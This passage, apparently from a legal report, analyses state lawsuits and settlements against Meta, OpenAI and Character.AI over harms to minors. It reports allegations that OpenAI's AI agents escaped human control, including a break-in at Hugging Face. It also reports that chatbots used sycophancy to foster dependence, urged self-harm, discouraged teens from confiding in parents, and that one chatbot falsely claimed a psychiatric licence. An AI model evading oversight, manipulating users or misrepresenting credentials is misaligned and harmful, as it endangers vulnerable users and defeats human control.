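### Critics of the settlement and the states' replies

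Meta can easily afford the deal. In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), Meetali Jain, director of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, called the sum "a rounding error for Meta." Even if the rivals join in, the instalments come to about $1.7 billion a year, which Meta took in from advertising in less than three days in the second quarter of 2026. The threat of a verdict, further trials and testimony from Meta's chief executive may have mattered more to the company than the price. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media, disagreed, telling Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement proved "the prospect of paying real money works."

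Other critics object that Meta can keep the parts of its apps that most encourage overuse. Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy, called the recommendation algorithms "the real central miss". Teenagers can switch to a chronological feed, but Cooper noted that very few users change default settings. Meta can also keep endless scrolling. Jain argued that the deal relies too heavily on parents, since many protections require a parent to understand the settings and have time to manage them.

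The legal scholar Matthew Lawrence worried that the auditor would check only whether Meta had introduced the measures, rather than whether fewer children were using the apps compulsively. This criticism matters most for anyone who wants to copy the settlement. Meta could obey every term while children were no better off, and the auditor might have nothing to report. Cooper pointed out that the agreement allows the auditor and the states to measure harm but does not require them to. Whether they would do so depended on a work plan they still had to negotiate with Meta. The underlying data and full audit reports would be confidential, which several critics complained about, although the auditor must publish a summary of each report.

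The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has long opposed mandatory age checks because they make everyone give up personal information and keep young people from lawful speech. The settlement is open to both objections. Adults will have their ages assessed too, although Meta may keep data collected solely for age checks only as long as it needs it, which partly answers the privacy objection. A 17-year-old will need a parent's permission to follow an election count on Instagram at 1 a.m., and the agreement does little to address the speech objection beyond leaving messaging open at all hours.

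*Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (EPIC, 2026) says that more will be needed to address the data practices behind the harm, and that thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

The states answer most of this by saying that the settlement works quickly and a court can enforce it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, stressed that Meta must make the changes within months. Wisconsin called the deal a "down payment" on a safer industry. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, observed that neither side gets everything it wants from a settlement and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied. The states have a fair point, because a victory at trial would have led to appeals, and children would have kept using the unchanged apps in the meantime. But by settling, the states gave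 up the chance of a ruling on whether features such as endless scrolling are unfair, which they could have used against other companies.

### From platforms to chatbots

Claims about a company's own statements apply to chatbots almost unchanged, since a company can be accused of deceptively calling its product safe for teenagers whether it runs a social network or a language model. Florida's complaint against OpenAI combines deception and design claims, as the social media cases do. Chatbot companies could also adopt the remedies from those cases, such as checking ages, limiting teenagers' hours, muting notifications at night and paying for an auditor, and they would now find it harder to argue that such measures are impossible.

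The Meta settlement will not cover chatbots. Its definition of a new rival specifically excludes products that are mainly AI chatbots. If teenagers who have used up their two hours on Instagram switch to an AI companion, the refusal of the company behind it to adopt any limits will not affect what Meta owes or how strict Meta's limits are.

Chatbots differ from social media platforms most in that they produce their own words rather than distributing other people's. This should weaken the defence that the harmful content came from someone else, though companies can point out that a user's prompts helped to shape it. The difference also helps states prove harm, because a chat log records exactly what the chatbot told the user, whereas a teenager's feed may contain thousands of posts and it is hard to show which of them did any damage.

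But the difference makes it harder to decide what the company must do. The states could ask Meta to change the features around posts without changing the posts themselves. In many chatbot cases the alleged harm lies in the replies, and a two-hour limit would not have prevented the advice Utah says My AI gave. To prevent such a reply, a company has to change the model's tuning, instructions or filters, and it may argue that a court order to do so regulates speech. An auditor can check in a few minutes whether an app locks at midnight, but could test only a sample of a chatbot's conversations and would have to decide how many bad replies are too many.

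The Meta settlement requires the company to keep interrupting teenagers' repeated exposure to certain material that is acceptable in single posts but harmful in volume, such as posts about dieting or emotional distress. This less noticed requirement may be a better model for chatbots than the settlement's time limits. Long chatbot conversations can cause a similar problem, because each reply may look harmless while hundreds of them reinforce a user's despair or delusion. A filter that checks one message at a time would miss the pattern, so a chatbot company would have to monitor whole conversations.

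Chatbot companies will probably have less time to prepare than Meta did. The states took almost five years to get from their first investigation of social media to a trial against Meta. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers would not have "5-7 years to drag out their kid/teen strategy."

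## Lawsuits over what companies say about safety

In most of their suits against OpenAI, the states mainly allege deception, the claim that carries over most easily from the social media cases.

### The elements of deception

The usual legal test for deception is a three-part test from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and many states use something close to it. In the case against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General relies on a version from the state's supreme court.

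The state first has to identify something the company said or left out. Silence alone is rarely enough, but it is easier to challenge a half-truth, in which the company praises a product and leaves out a risk that would change how people understood the praise. Florida alleges that OpenAI did this in posts promoting ChatGPT for managing users' health without mentioning that it makes mistakes.

The statement or omission must also be likely to mislead a reasonable person. A survey of what people took an advertisement to mean is useful evidence. If the company addressed a particular group, such as parents, courts that follow the FTC ask how a reasonable member of that group would have understood the statement.

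Finally, the point has to be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that safety claims are material.

Companies usually respond that their statements were puffery, or sales talk too vague for anyone to rely on. That defense fits a claim that a company "cares" about safety better than a claim that a 14-year-old's account blocks sexual content, which anyone can test. Context can also turn a boast into a factual claim. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a dispute between competitors, a federal appeals court found that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself but became misleading once Papa John's ran it alongside advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut had not proved that the claim affected what customers bought.

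Most states do not require proof of intent, so what a company knew mainly affects the penalty. Florida can collect up to $10,000 per violation only if the violation was wilful, which includes cases where the company should have known its conduct was deceptive. Common-law fraud is harder to prove because the plaintiff generally must show that the company knew its statement was false and that someone relied on it.

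### Florida's case

Florida filed its complaint in a state court in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. It sued five OpenAI entities, including the nonprofit foundation and the company that runs ChatGPT, as well as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The ten counts are:

1. Unfair practices, such as releasing ChatGPT without adequate safety testing or age checks
2. Unconscionable practices, including take-it-or-leave-it terms that children cannot negotiate
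3. Deceptive practices
4. Unfair collection of children's data
5. Negligence
6. Gross negligence
7. Strict product liability for a design defect
8. Strict product liability for failure to warn
9. Fraudulent misrepresentation
10. Public nuisance

The fraud count is the only one that leaves out Altman. Florida alleges that he personally chose which features to release and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in 2024. Those allegations matter because an executive is generally liable for deception that he took part in or controlled, but not simply for running the company.

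Much of the other material on Altman concerns alleged dishonesty towards colleagues and directors. The board briefly removed him in November 2023 after concluding that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board." This material is weak evidence that OpenAI deceived consumers unless it shows what Altman knew about ChatGPT's safety.

#### The statements and the evidence

According to Orlando Weekly, Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental controls page, which includes the phrase "Built with safety in mind", and responds, "Not so." The state also challenges OpenAI's statement that safety is core to its mission, its assurances about teenagers, and advertisements in which families use ChatGPT to run a farm and a tamale business. It also challenges Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

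OpenAI can plausibly call several of these statements puffery. The mission statement describes an attitude, and few people would take the line about experts literally. Florida has a stronger case when it alleges that OpenAI falsely claimed ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing, because a court can compare what OpenAI said with the company's own testing rules and records.

Florida's most specific evidence concerns testing. The state alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation. OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, allegedly admitted later that the process had been "squeezed". An employee said, "We basically failed at the process."

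Florida argues that ChatGPT is dangerous, citing tests in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers. ChatGPT typically gave them a brief warning and then detailed advice on drug use, extreme dieting or self-harm. The state also cites several deaths, including those of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and two people killed in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. State prosecutors opened a separate criminal investigation after reviewing the gunman's chats with ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General.

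Florida took almost all of this from news reports, published research and other people's lawsuits. It claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. These sources may be enough to survive a motion to dismiss, but at trial the state will need witnesses and internal records. Some of the research it cites covers AI chatbots in general. For instance, a broadcasters' study found errors in about 45% of answers about world events, but that figure combines ChatGPT with other chatbots.

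OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT was responsible for the Florida State shooting, saying the chatbot only provided factual information, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026). That defense addresses the negligence claims more than the deception claim, because a company can mislead parents about a risk even if the risk has never led to a death.

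Florida is seeking permanent court orders, civil penalties, and damages, including triple and punitive damages. In September it also asked the court to halt ChatGPT's development while the case continues.

### Eight suits in one day

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. The states coordinated the suits and used the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (Opsahl, 2026) reported that four of the attorneys general announced their plans together at the Iowa Capitol. All eight attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

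Suing separately lets each state use its own statute before a local judge. OpenAI may therefore have to win the same argument nine times, counting Florida, because a victory over Iowa would not end Kansas's case. The courts could well disagree about whether the same sentence is misleading.

#### What the states share

In all eight suits, the states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. They also accuse the company of falsely presenting the chatbot as trustworthy and reliable. They describe a façade of safety that included OpenAI's nonprofit status, its 12+ and 13+ age ratings for the ChatGPT app, and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research.

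The age ratings are better evidence of deception than the computing pledge, since parents use the ratings to decide what a child may install. Florida says OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI but gave it only 1% to 2%. A broken promise is usually deceptive only if the company never meant to keep it, and probably few people chose ChatGPT because of how OpenAI allocated its computing power.

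The states also cite the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped human control. These incidents are hard to address under consumer law because the hacked companies were not consumers whom OpenAI had misled. To link the incidents to consumer deception, the states allege that OpenAI led the public to believe it tested its models adequately, according to Fortune. If a court accepts that argument, a security failure that affected no ChatGPT users could be evidence of consumer deception.

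#### Where the suits differ

Iowa's complaint includes a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. Montana adds a claim under state privacy law. Nebraska relies on two consumer protection statutes and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents. Idaho uses the strongest language, accusing OpenAI of creating "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

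The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026) reports that Arkansas is suing under its deceptive practices law and a law on children's online privacy. The state seeks $10,000 per violation, another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person, refunds and damages. It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, and to ban self-improving models until OpenAI can show that they will act in line with human values.

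Those last two requests would be very demanding safety duties, but they are hard to justify on a finding of deception alone. Judges usually fit an order to the violation. If OpenAI had misrepresented its testing, a judge could reasonably appoint a monitor to check its future claims about testing. A ban on self-improving models would need another legal basis, because a company can build one without misleading anyone.

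#### OpenAI's reply to the states

OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole AI industry, "not just one company." The call for industry-wide policies may appeal to legislators, but it is a weak defence in court, because a company cannot excuse a misleading advertisement by showing that its rivals run similar ones.

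OpenAI's argument about timing is stronger. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections, and Fortune notes that all of the states' allegations may concern earlier events. The states replied that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous. The improvement hardly matters for penalties, because a state can punish past deception. But a court considering an injunction will ask whether the deception is likely to continue.

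### The Texas suit

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in Collin County on October 23. The petition has two counts, one under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act and one under a children's online safety law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). Parts of it match Florida's complaint word for word, including the allegation that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability." Texas is seeking a ban on minors using ChatGPT, independent safety reviews, and $10,000 per violation, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026).

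Klibanoff (2026) pointed out in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was running for the US Senate with the support of Elon Musk, who competes with OpenAI. This may affect how people see the suit, but Paxton's motives have little bearing on whether OpenAI misled Texans.

No court appears to have ruled yet, in these cases or in California's, on whether any of OpenAI's statements about safety were deceptive.

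### "Helps keep teens safe by default"

OpenAI posted on LinkedIn that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Florida quotes this statement in its fraud count and uses the same facts to support its deception count. The state can easily prove that OpenAI made the statement, so the first dispute is whether it is specific enough to be false.

OpenAI would emphasise the word "helps", since a measure can help keep people safe without preventing every death, as seat belts do. Florida would emphasise "by default", which parents would take to mean that protections are on without anyone having to find a setting. A court can check that factual claim by opening an account.

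Florida alleges that in June 2026 anyone could use the free version of ChatGPT without an age check. The paid version asked for an age but did not verify it. Parents could receive alerts only if they had linked their account to their child's, and even then only in "limited situations."

OpenAI would point to its safeguards. It told Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, that its model for teenagers has protections designed to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit material, and that ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. Both sides could be right about the facts, because the safeguards may be on by default for every account that OpenAI recognises as a teenager's yet do nothing for a 14-year-old who uses ChatGPT without an account. The question would then be whether a reasonable parent would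 take "teens" to mean all teenagers or only those OpenAI has identified. The first reading seems more natural.

OpenAI could also point to its terms, which set a minimum age of 13 and require a parent's permission for anyone under 18. It has also published warnings, such as a statement in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might give "advice on committing crimes". But a parent who sees a reassuring post is unlikely to read the terms or a technical report, and the FTC has long maintained that fine print does not cure a misleading headline. The permission rule does not help OpenAI much if, as Florida alleges, the company never checks that a parent has agreed. The warning about crime could hurt OpenAI, because Florida cites it as proof that the company knew of the danger.

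Florida's biggest problem may be showing that the statement was false when OpenAI made it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate published its tests in August 2025, a month before OpenAI introduced parental controls. Florida says that Raine and several other people named in the complaint used GPT-4o, but it cites the LinkedIn post as it appeared in June 2026. If OpenAI wrote the post after adding the controls, Florida needs tests of the product the post described. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and Common Sense Media reported in October that some of its protections did not work as intended. If OpenAI still makes the same promise, that report would support a claim that it is misleading parents now.

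Materiality should be easy to prove, since few things matter more to parents than whether a product is safe for their child. OpenAI told Levy that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or productivity. Safety would still matter to parents even though these figures might suggest that serious harm is rare, and the average could be this low even if a small group of teenagers use ChatGPT for hours.

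The deception count does not depend on whether any parent saw the post. For the fraud count, the state would have to find people who relied on the post, which could be difficult because it appeared on a professional networking site. If Florida won on this sentence alone, OpenAI could probably comply by deleting the words "by default".

### When a company has to do more than say less

A company that stays silent about safety loses some business, because parents and schools want reassurance before they let children use a chatbot. But deception law generally allows it to stay silent and leave the chatbot unchanged. The law may also discourage openness. The states are using OpenAI's research pledge and published warnings against it, so lawyers at other companies have reason to advise against similar pledges and warnings.

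Deception law does require a company to test its chatbot, but only while it makes safety claims about it. Under a long-standing FTC doctrine, anyone who makes a factual claim about a product implies that they already have a reasonable basis for it. A company that wants to call its chatbot safe for teenagers would therefore first have to test it with teenagers' conversations in mind. If a later version behaves differently, the old tests may no longer support the claim.

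A company that misleads people by omitting a risk can be required to warn them about it. If a court finds that OpenAI's ordinary marketing does this, deleting one sentence will not be enough. Florida has asked for an order against both misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and failing to warn of them. Such an order would need to specify which risks the warning must cover and where it must appear. Otherwise, the company could comply with a line at the bottom of the screen saying that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

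Some safety claims are hard to avoid. App stores require an age rating, and a company that offers parental controls has to tell parents what they do. If a 13+ rating is misleading, the company must either make the app suitable for 13-year-olds or raise the rating. A higher rating can keep children from using the app, because parents can set a child's phone to block apps rated above a certain age.

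In its most ambitious deception theory, Florida alleges that ChatGPT falsely presents itself as having human characteristics by using "I" and emotional language. If a court agreed, OpenAI would have to change how the model talks, because there would be no advertisement to withdraw. The argument is weak for most adults, who know they are using a computer program and whom a pronoun is unlikely to mislead. It is much stronger when a chatbot tells a lonely teenager that it loves them or, as states allege of Character.AI, claims to be a licensed professional.

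Finally, a company cannot stay silent where the law requires a safety report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release new models. It also prohibits materially false statements about those risks. The law is more relevant to AI agents that escape human control than to chatbots that harm troubled teenagers, because it defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that truthfully reported a serious risk of this kind would still not be deceiving anyone by releasing the model.

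## Unfair practices and breaches of other statutes

A company that promises nothing about safety faces little risk under deception law, but the way its product works can still be an unfair practice. If a court finds a feature unfair, the company has to change the feature, because there may be no statement it could withdraw instead.

### The three-part test

The FTC adopted the usual test for unfairness in 1980, and Congress wrote it into the Federal Trade Commission Act in 1994. The state has to prove substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh, but it doesn't have to prove that the company made any claim about the product.

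In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court applied the unfairness test to a company whose website let people create and send cheques. The company did little to check that users controlled the bank accounts they drew on, and fraudsters used the site to take money from strangers. Neovi blamed the fraudsters, but the court held the company responsible because it had built a system that made fraud easy. Many state consumer protection statutes direct judges to consider federal decisions like this one, so a state could cite *Neovi* against a chatbot company that fails to check users' ages.

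### Applying the test to a companion chatbot

Suppose a companion app lets a 13-year-old girl talk to an affectionate character for hours every night. She gave a false birth date when she signed up, and the app checked nothing else. A state sues, arguing that it is unfair to offer long emotional conversations without an age check.

The state must first show a substantial injury, which usually means lost money or harm to health. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, emotional distress alone is not ordinarily enough. Evidence of self-harm or medical treatment would therefore help the state much more than proof that the girl became attached to the character. The state does not need such evidence for every child, because a significant risk of concrete harm can also count. The company would argue that unhappy children seek out companion apps, so a link between heavy use and distress is weak evidence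 that the app caused the distress. Its own records might resolve this dispute if it had tested a less affectionate version of the character and found that fewer users had problems.

The next issue is whether the girl or her parents could reasonably have avoided the injury. She can close the app, but a character that begs her to stay makes that harder, and a 13-year-old is unlikely to foresee that months of conversation might harm her. Her parents can't step in if they don't know about the account. In *FTC v. Amazon* (2016), a federal judge found that many parents could not reasonably have avoided charges their children ran up in apps advertised as free.

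The company would reply that parents can block apps on a child's phone, and that this child lied about her age. The lie is a weak excuse if the company knew that children routinely gave false birth dates and did nothing about it. Parental controls are a better answer, provided they work and parents know about them. Kentucky's case against Character.AI is stronger on this point because the state's Attorney General alleges that the app had no parental controls.

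Weighing the benefits is probably the hardest part for a judge. The girl may enjoy the conversations or feel less lonely, and without an age check, adults can use the app without showing identification. But the judge has to weigh the benefits of this particular practice, not those of chatbots in general. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for minors suggests that a company can remove the feature and still offer an app. Giella writes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called its changes "more conservative than our peers". Those peers could cite the remark as evidence of normal industry practice, but a practice can be unfair even if every competitor does the same.

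Even if the state wins on all three parts of the test, a judge would still have to choose a remedy. A ban on minors is one option, but a nightly time limit might prevent most of the injury while preserving most of the benefit, and so might retuning the character to encourage the girl to talk to people she knows.

### States with other tests

Before 1980, the FTC used a looser test, which lawyers call the cigarette rule because the agency devised it for cigarette advertising. Its three criteria are whether a practice offends public policy, whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injures consumers. A practice need not meet all three. Courts in Connecticut and Illinois still use versions of this test, which gives a state more ways to win but makes the result harder to predict.

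The Florida Attorney General relies on both tests in the state's case against OpenAI, quoting the state supreme court's version of the older test and asserting in a single sentence that the three parts of the newer one are met. Six of the ten unfair practices listed in the complaint concern the product itself: two involve missing or inadequate age checks, and the others involve parental consent, harmful information within children's reach, features that promote compulsive use, and inadequate safety testing. The remaining four concern missing warnings or false impressions, so they largely repeat the deception count. At trial, Florida would have to produce evidence on benefits and avoidability that the complaint does not yet contain.

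Fewer states lack a general ban on unfair practices than in 2018, because Colorado added one in 2019 and Minnesota did in 2023. Without one, as in Virginia according to the 2018 count, the attorney general needs evidence of deception or a more specific law to challenge a chatbot's design.

### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in Franklin Circuit Court on January 8, 2026, in a case Bloomberg Government called a blueprint for other states. Besides unfairness and deception, the complaint includes two data protection and privacy counts and one for unjust enrichment, which would make the defendants give up money they should not have gained.

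The unfairness claims concern the chatbots' human-like design and the lack of effective age checks. Kentucky alleges that the company drew in children with chatbots "intentionally modeled to simulate friendship, empathy, and trust", then used what the children told them to train its model and earn subscription revenue. The state could therefore try to prove physical or psychological harm, the taking of private information, or both. The taking of information is easier to prove but would lead to a weaker safety duty. If Kentucky won only on data, the company could comply by no longer collecting children's conversations, without making the chatbots' replies safer.

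Kentucky argues that the founders knew of the danger from their work on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google decided not to release, partly because of safety concerns. Shazeer later said in an interview that he wanted to launch Character.AI "as fast as we can." This evidence could affect the size of any penalty, because Kentucky can collect $2,000 per violation only for wilful violations.

On October 7, Kentucky filed a version of its complaint without the redactions that had hidden much of the evidence. According to Horwitz (2026), reporting for Reuters, it describes several conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm. It also cites an email that a user sent to the company's help centre in March 2025 about a chatbot that had mocked the user's mental illness and urged suicide. The email could show that the company knew about such replies. The conversations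 are harder to assess because, as Horwitz notes, it is unclear how they came about. The filing also does not give everyone's ages, though it alleges that some were children. If investigators had prompted the replies as a test, the transcripts would prove that the chatbots could produce them, but not that the replies had harmed anyone.

After Kentucky sued, Character.AI said that user safety was its highest priority and that it had gone "much further than the law requires" by removing open-ended chats for minors, according to Legal Reader. No statute specifically required that change, but Kentucky argues that the general ban on unfair practices already required better protection. Kentucky also disputes how much the company changed, alleging that children could get around the restriction with a false birth date and that a new feature, Stories, let minors set up romantic and violent scenes between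 chatbots.

Kentucky wants an order against unfair practices in the app's "creation, design, promotion, and distribution." An order covering design could go beyond advertising, but the state has not yet specified which features must change. No court appears to have ruled on its claims. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy five days after the unredacted complaint. This makes the founders more important as defendants, because Kentucky could seek penalties from them personally.

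The eight states that sued OpenAI in October made a similar argument about design. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states allege that the company used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to manipulate users and make them dependent on ChatGPT.

### Using a breach of one law to prove a breach of another

A state can also argue that a practice is unfair or unlawful because it breaks some other law. The state then does not have to persuade a judge that the practice fails an open-ended test, since legislators have already prohibited it. States differ in how they can use other laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful" business practice, so its attorney general can base a claim on a breach of almost any statute. Florida's law is narrower because the other law must itself prohibit unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices. Kentucky cites other statutes as evidence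 of the public policy that an unfair practice offends.

#### Children's data

Florida relies on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the federal law on collecting data from children under 13. COPPA requires a company to notify parents, get their verifiable consent, let them review the data, collect no more than an activity needs, and keep it secure. The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT begins collecting personal data as soon as someone starts a conversation, even without an account, and that it stores the data in its memory feature once the person has an account.

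Florida alleges only that the COPPA breach is an unfair practice under Florida law. It is not enforcing COPPA directly, because it wants to stay in state court. A federal judge returned the case there in September 2026, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026).

OpenAI's best defence may be that COPPA covers only services directed at children and companies that actually know they are collecting a child's data. ChatGPT is for a general audience. Florida alleges that OpenAI knows children under 13 use ChatGPT and can enter false birth dates, but knowing that some of its millions of users are children is different from knowing that a particular user is a child. An awkward side effect of this rule is that a company may avoid COPPA by never estimating its users' ages, because the estimates may give it the knowledge that makes the law apply.

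If Florida won, OpenAI would have to get a parent's consent before saving the conversations of a child under 13 or using them for training. It might instead find a reliable way to keep those children out. Either would be a real change to the product, but COPPA does not regulate what the chatbot says or protect teenagers aged 13 and older.

States can also sue directly under their own privacy laws. Kentucky filed the first suit under its Consumer Data Protection Act eight days after the law took effect (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*). In that count, the state asks the court to declare that the company will break the law if it carries on, and to issue an order preventing it. The act normally gives a company 30 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, which may explain the cautious wording.

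#### Chatbots that claim to be doctors

Pennsylvania used its medical licensing law against Character.AI. The State Board of Medicine, not the attorney general, filed the case on May 1, 2026. The governor's administration called it the first enforcement action of its kind by a governor (Fortune, 2026). According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

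The investigator said he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could judge if medication would help, she said this was "within my remit as a Doctor." She also claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April.

The licensing law has two advantages over an unfairness claim. The state does not need to show that anyone was injured, and if the court finds unlawful practice, the statute provides that it "shall" order the practice to stop. Pennsylvania officials are asking for that order and have not requested penalties or a broader redesign.

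Character.AI can argue that Emilie is fiction, since it lets users create characters and has told them that characters are not real people. A disclaimer at the top of the screen is less convincing when the character, asked directly about its licence, gives a false number. The company could also argue that it never held itself out as a doctor, since the words came from a chatbot. Pennsylvania argues that the company practises medicine unlawfully by allowing its system to make these claims. There appears to be no ruling on that question yet.

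If Pennsylvania wins, the company will have to stop its characters from claiming to be licensed doctors, probably by removing some characters and filtering replies. The state could check compliance by repeating the investigator's test. But an order limited to medical titles might still let a character discuss depression in the same way if it called itself a friend. Illinois went further in 2025 by prohibiting companies from offering therapy by AI without a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is behind their advice.

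### Statutes written for companion chatbots

Several states have passed laws specifically for companion chatbots. New York's took effect first, in November 2025, followed by California's SB 243 in January 2026. Washington and Oregon passed theirs in 2026.

| | New York | California (SB 243) | Washington (HB 2225) | Oregon (SB 1546) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Operators of AI companions that simulate a lasting relationship | Operators of chatbots that can meet social needs over repeated conversations | Operators of companion chatbots | Operators of companion chatbots |
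| **Disclosure that it is AI** | At the start, up to once a day, and every three hours | When a reasonable person might think it is human | At the start and every three hours; every hour for minors | When a reasonable person might think it is human |
| **Crisis protocol** | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help | Prevent content on suicide and self-harm, refer users to help and publish the protocol | Detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and refer users to help | Detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and refer users to help |
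| **Limits for minors** | None specifically | Break reminders every three hours; measures against sexual content | Measures against sexual content and manipulative ways of prolonging use | Break reminders; measures against sexual content and some ways of prolonging use |
| **Reporting** | None | Annual report to the state from July 2027 | Public figures on crisis referrals | Annual report on crisis referrals |
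| **Who enforces** | Attorney general | Injured users; the state through its Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general and injured users | Injured users |
| **Penalty or damages** | Up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Remedies under the state's Consumer Protection Act | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| **Effective date** | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

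The crisis protocol requirements are the clearest safety duties. A company has to build a system that recognises when someone may be suicidal, whatever it has said in its marketing. But the statutes do not set a maximum error rate for these systems, whereas the Meta settlement sets one for age checks. If a company's protocol missed many users in danger, a state would have to argue that it did not meet the law.

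The protections for minors vary more. California's apply when the company knows that the user is a minor, but SB 243 does not require age checks, so the girl with the false birth date might never get a reminder to take a break. If she did, she could dismiss it and keep chatting. Washington's law addresses the harm in that example much more directly. It targets techniques such as excessive praise meant to create attachment, simulated distress when a child tries to leave, and encouragement to keep secrets from parents. To comply, a company might have to change its model's tuning and system instructions. Like California's protections, Washington's apply only when the company knows that the user is a minor, unless the chatbot is directed at minors.

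It is unclear how far these laws cover general-purpose chatbots. ChatGPT can remember personal details and talk about a user's feelings, which fits much of New York's definition, but OpenAI could argue that it did not design ChatGPT to simulate a relationship. That argument would be less useful in California, where the definition depends on what the chatbot is capable of.

No court appears to have found a company in breach of any of the four laws, and Washington's and Oregon's are not yet in force. But attorneys general have begun to invoke such statutes, as they did in Character.AI's bankruptcy. New York may be the easiest place to bring a first case because it can sue without finding an injured user. An investigator could leave a conversation running for three hours and check whether the reminder appeared.

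### Whether companies have fair notice

Companies object that a general ban on unfair practices does not tell them what to do. No consumer protection statute specifies how long a chatbot may talk to a teenager or how accurate an age check must be. An attorney general can wait until someone is hurt and then call the design unfair, and another state's attorney general may disagree. A cautious company might respond by barring its chatbot from discussing depression, which could leave some users worse off.

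The states reply that legislators deliberately used general terms because they could not predict every harmful practice. Federal courts have accepted a similar argument. After hackers broke into the hotel chain Wyndham's computers three times, the company complained that the FTC had never told it what security it needed. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), an appeals court held that Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct could fall within the statute. The company could tell from the three-part test that it had to weigh the likely harm against the cost of better security, and the FTC had also published guidance and brought earlier cases.

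Attorneys general can cite their 2025 letters, especially the detailed demands from December, as similar guidance. But the letters are not law, and the help-centre email that Kentucky cites predates both. Where a state can collect penalties only for wilful violations, a company that had no warning may also avoid them, though Florida counts a violation as wilful if the company should have known.

The notice objection is stronger when a court decides what to order. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to overhaul its data security to a reasonable standard, because the order did not specify what the company had to do and a judge could not fairly punish it for disobeying. A state that proves a chatbot's design unfair would face the same difficulty if it asked only for "reasonable" safeguards. It would do better to ask for measures like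 those in Washington's law, which a company can build into its product and a court can check.

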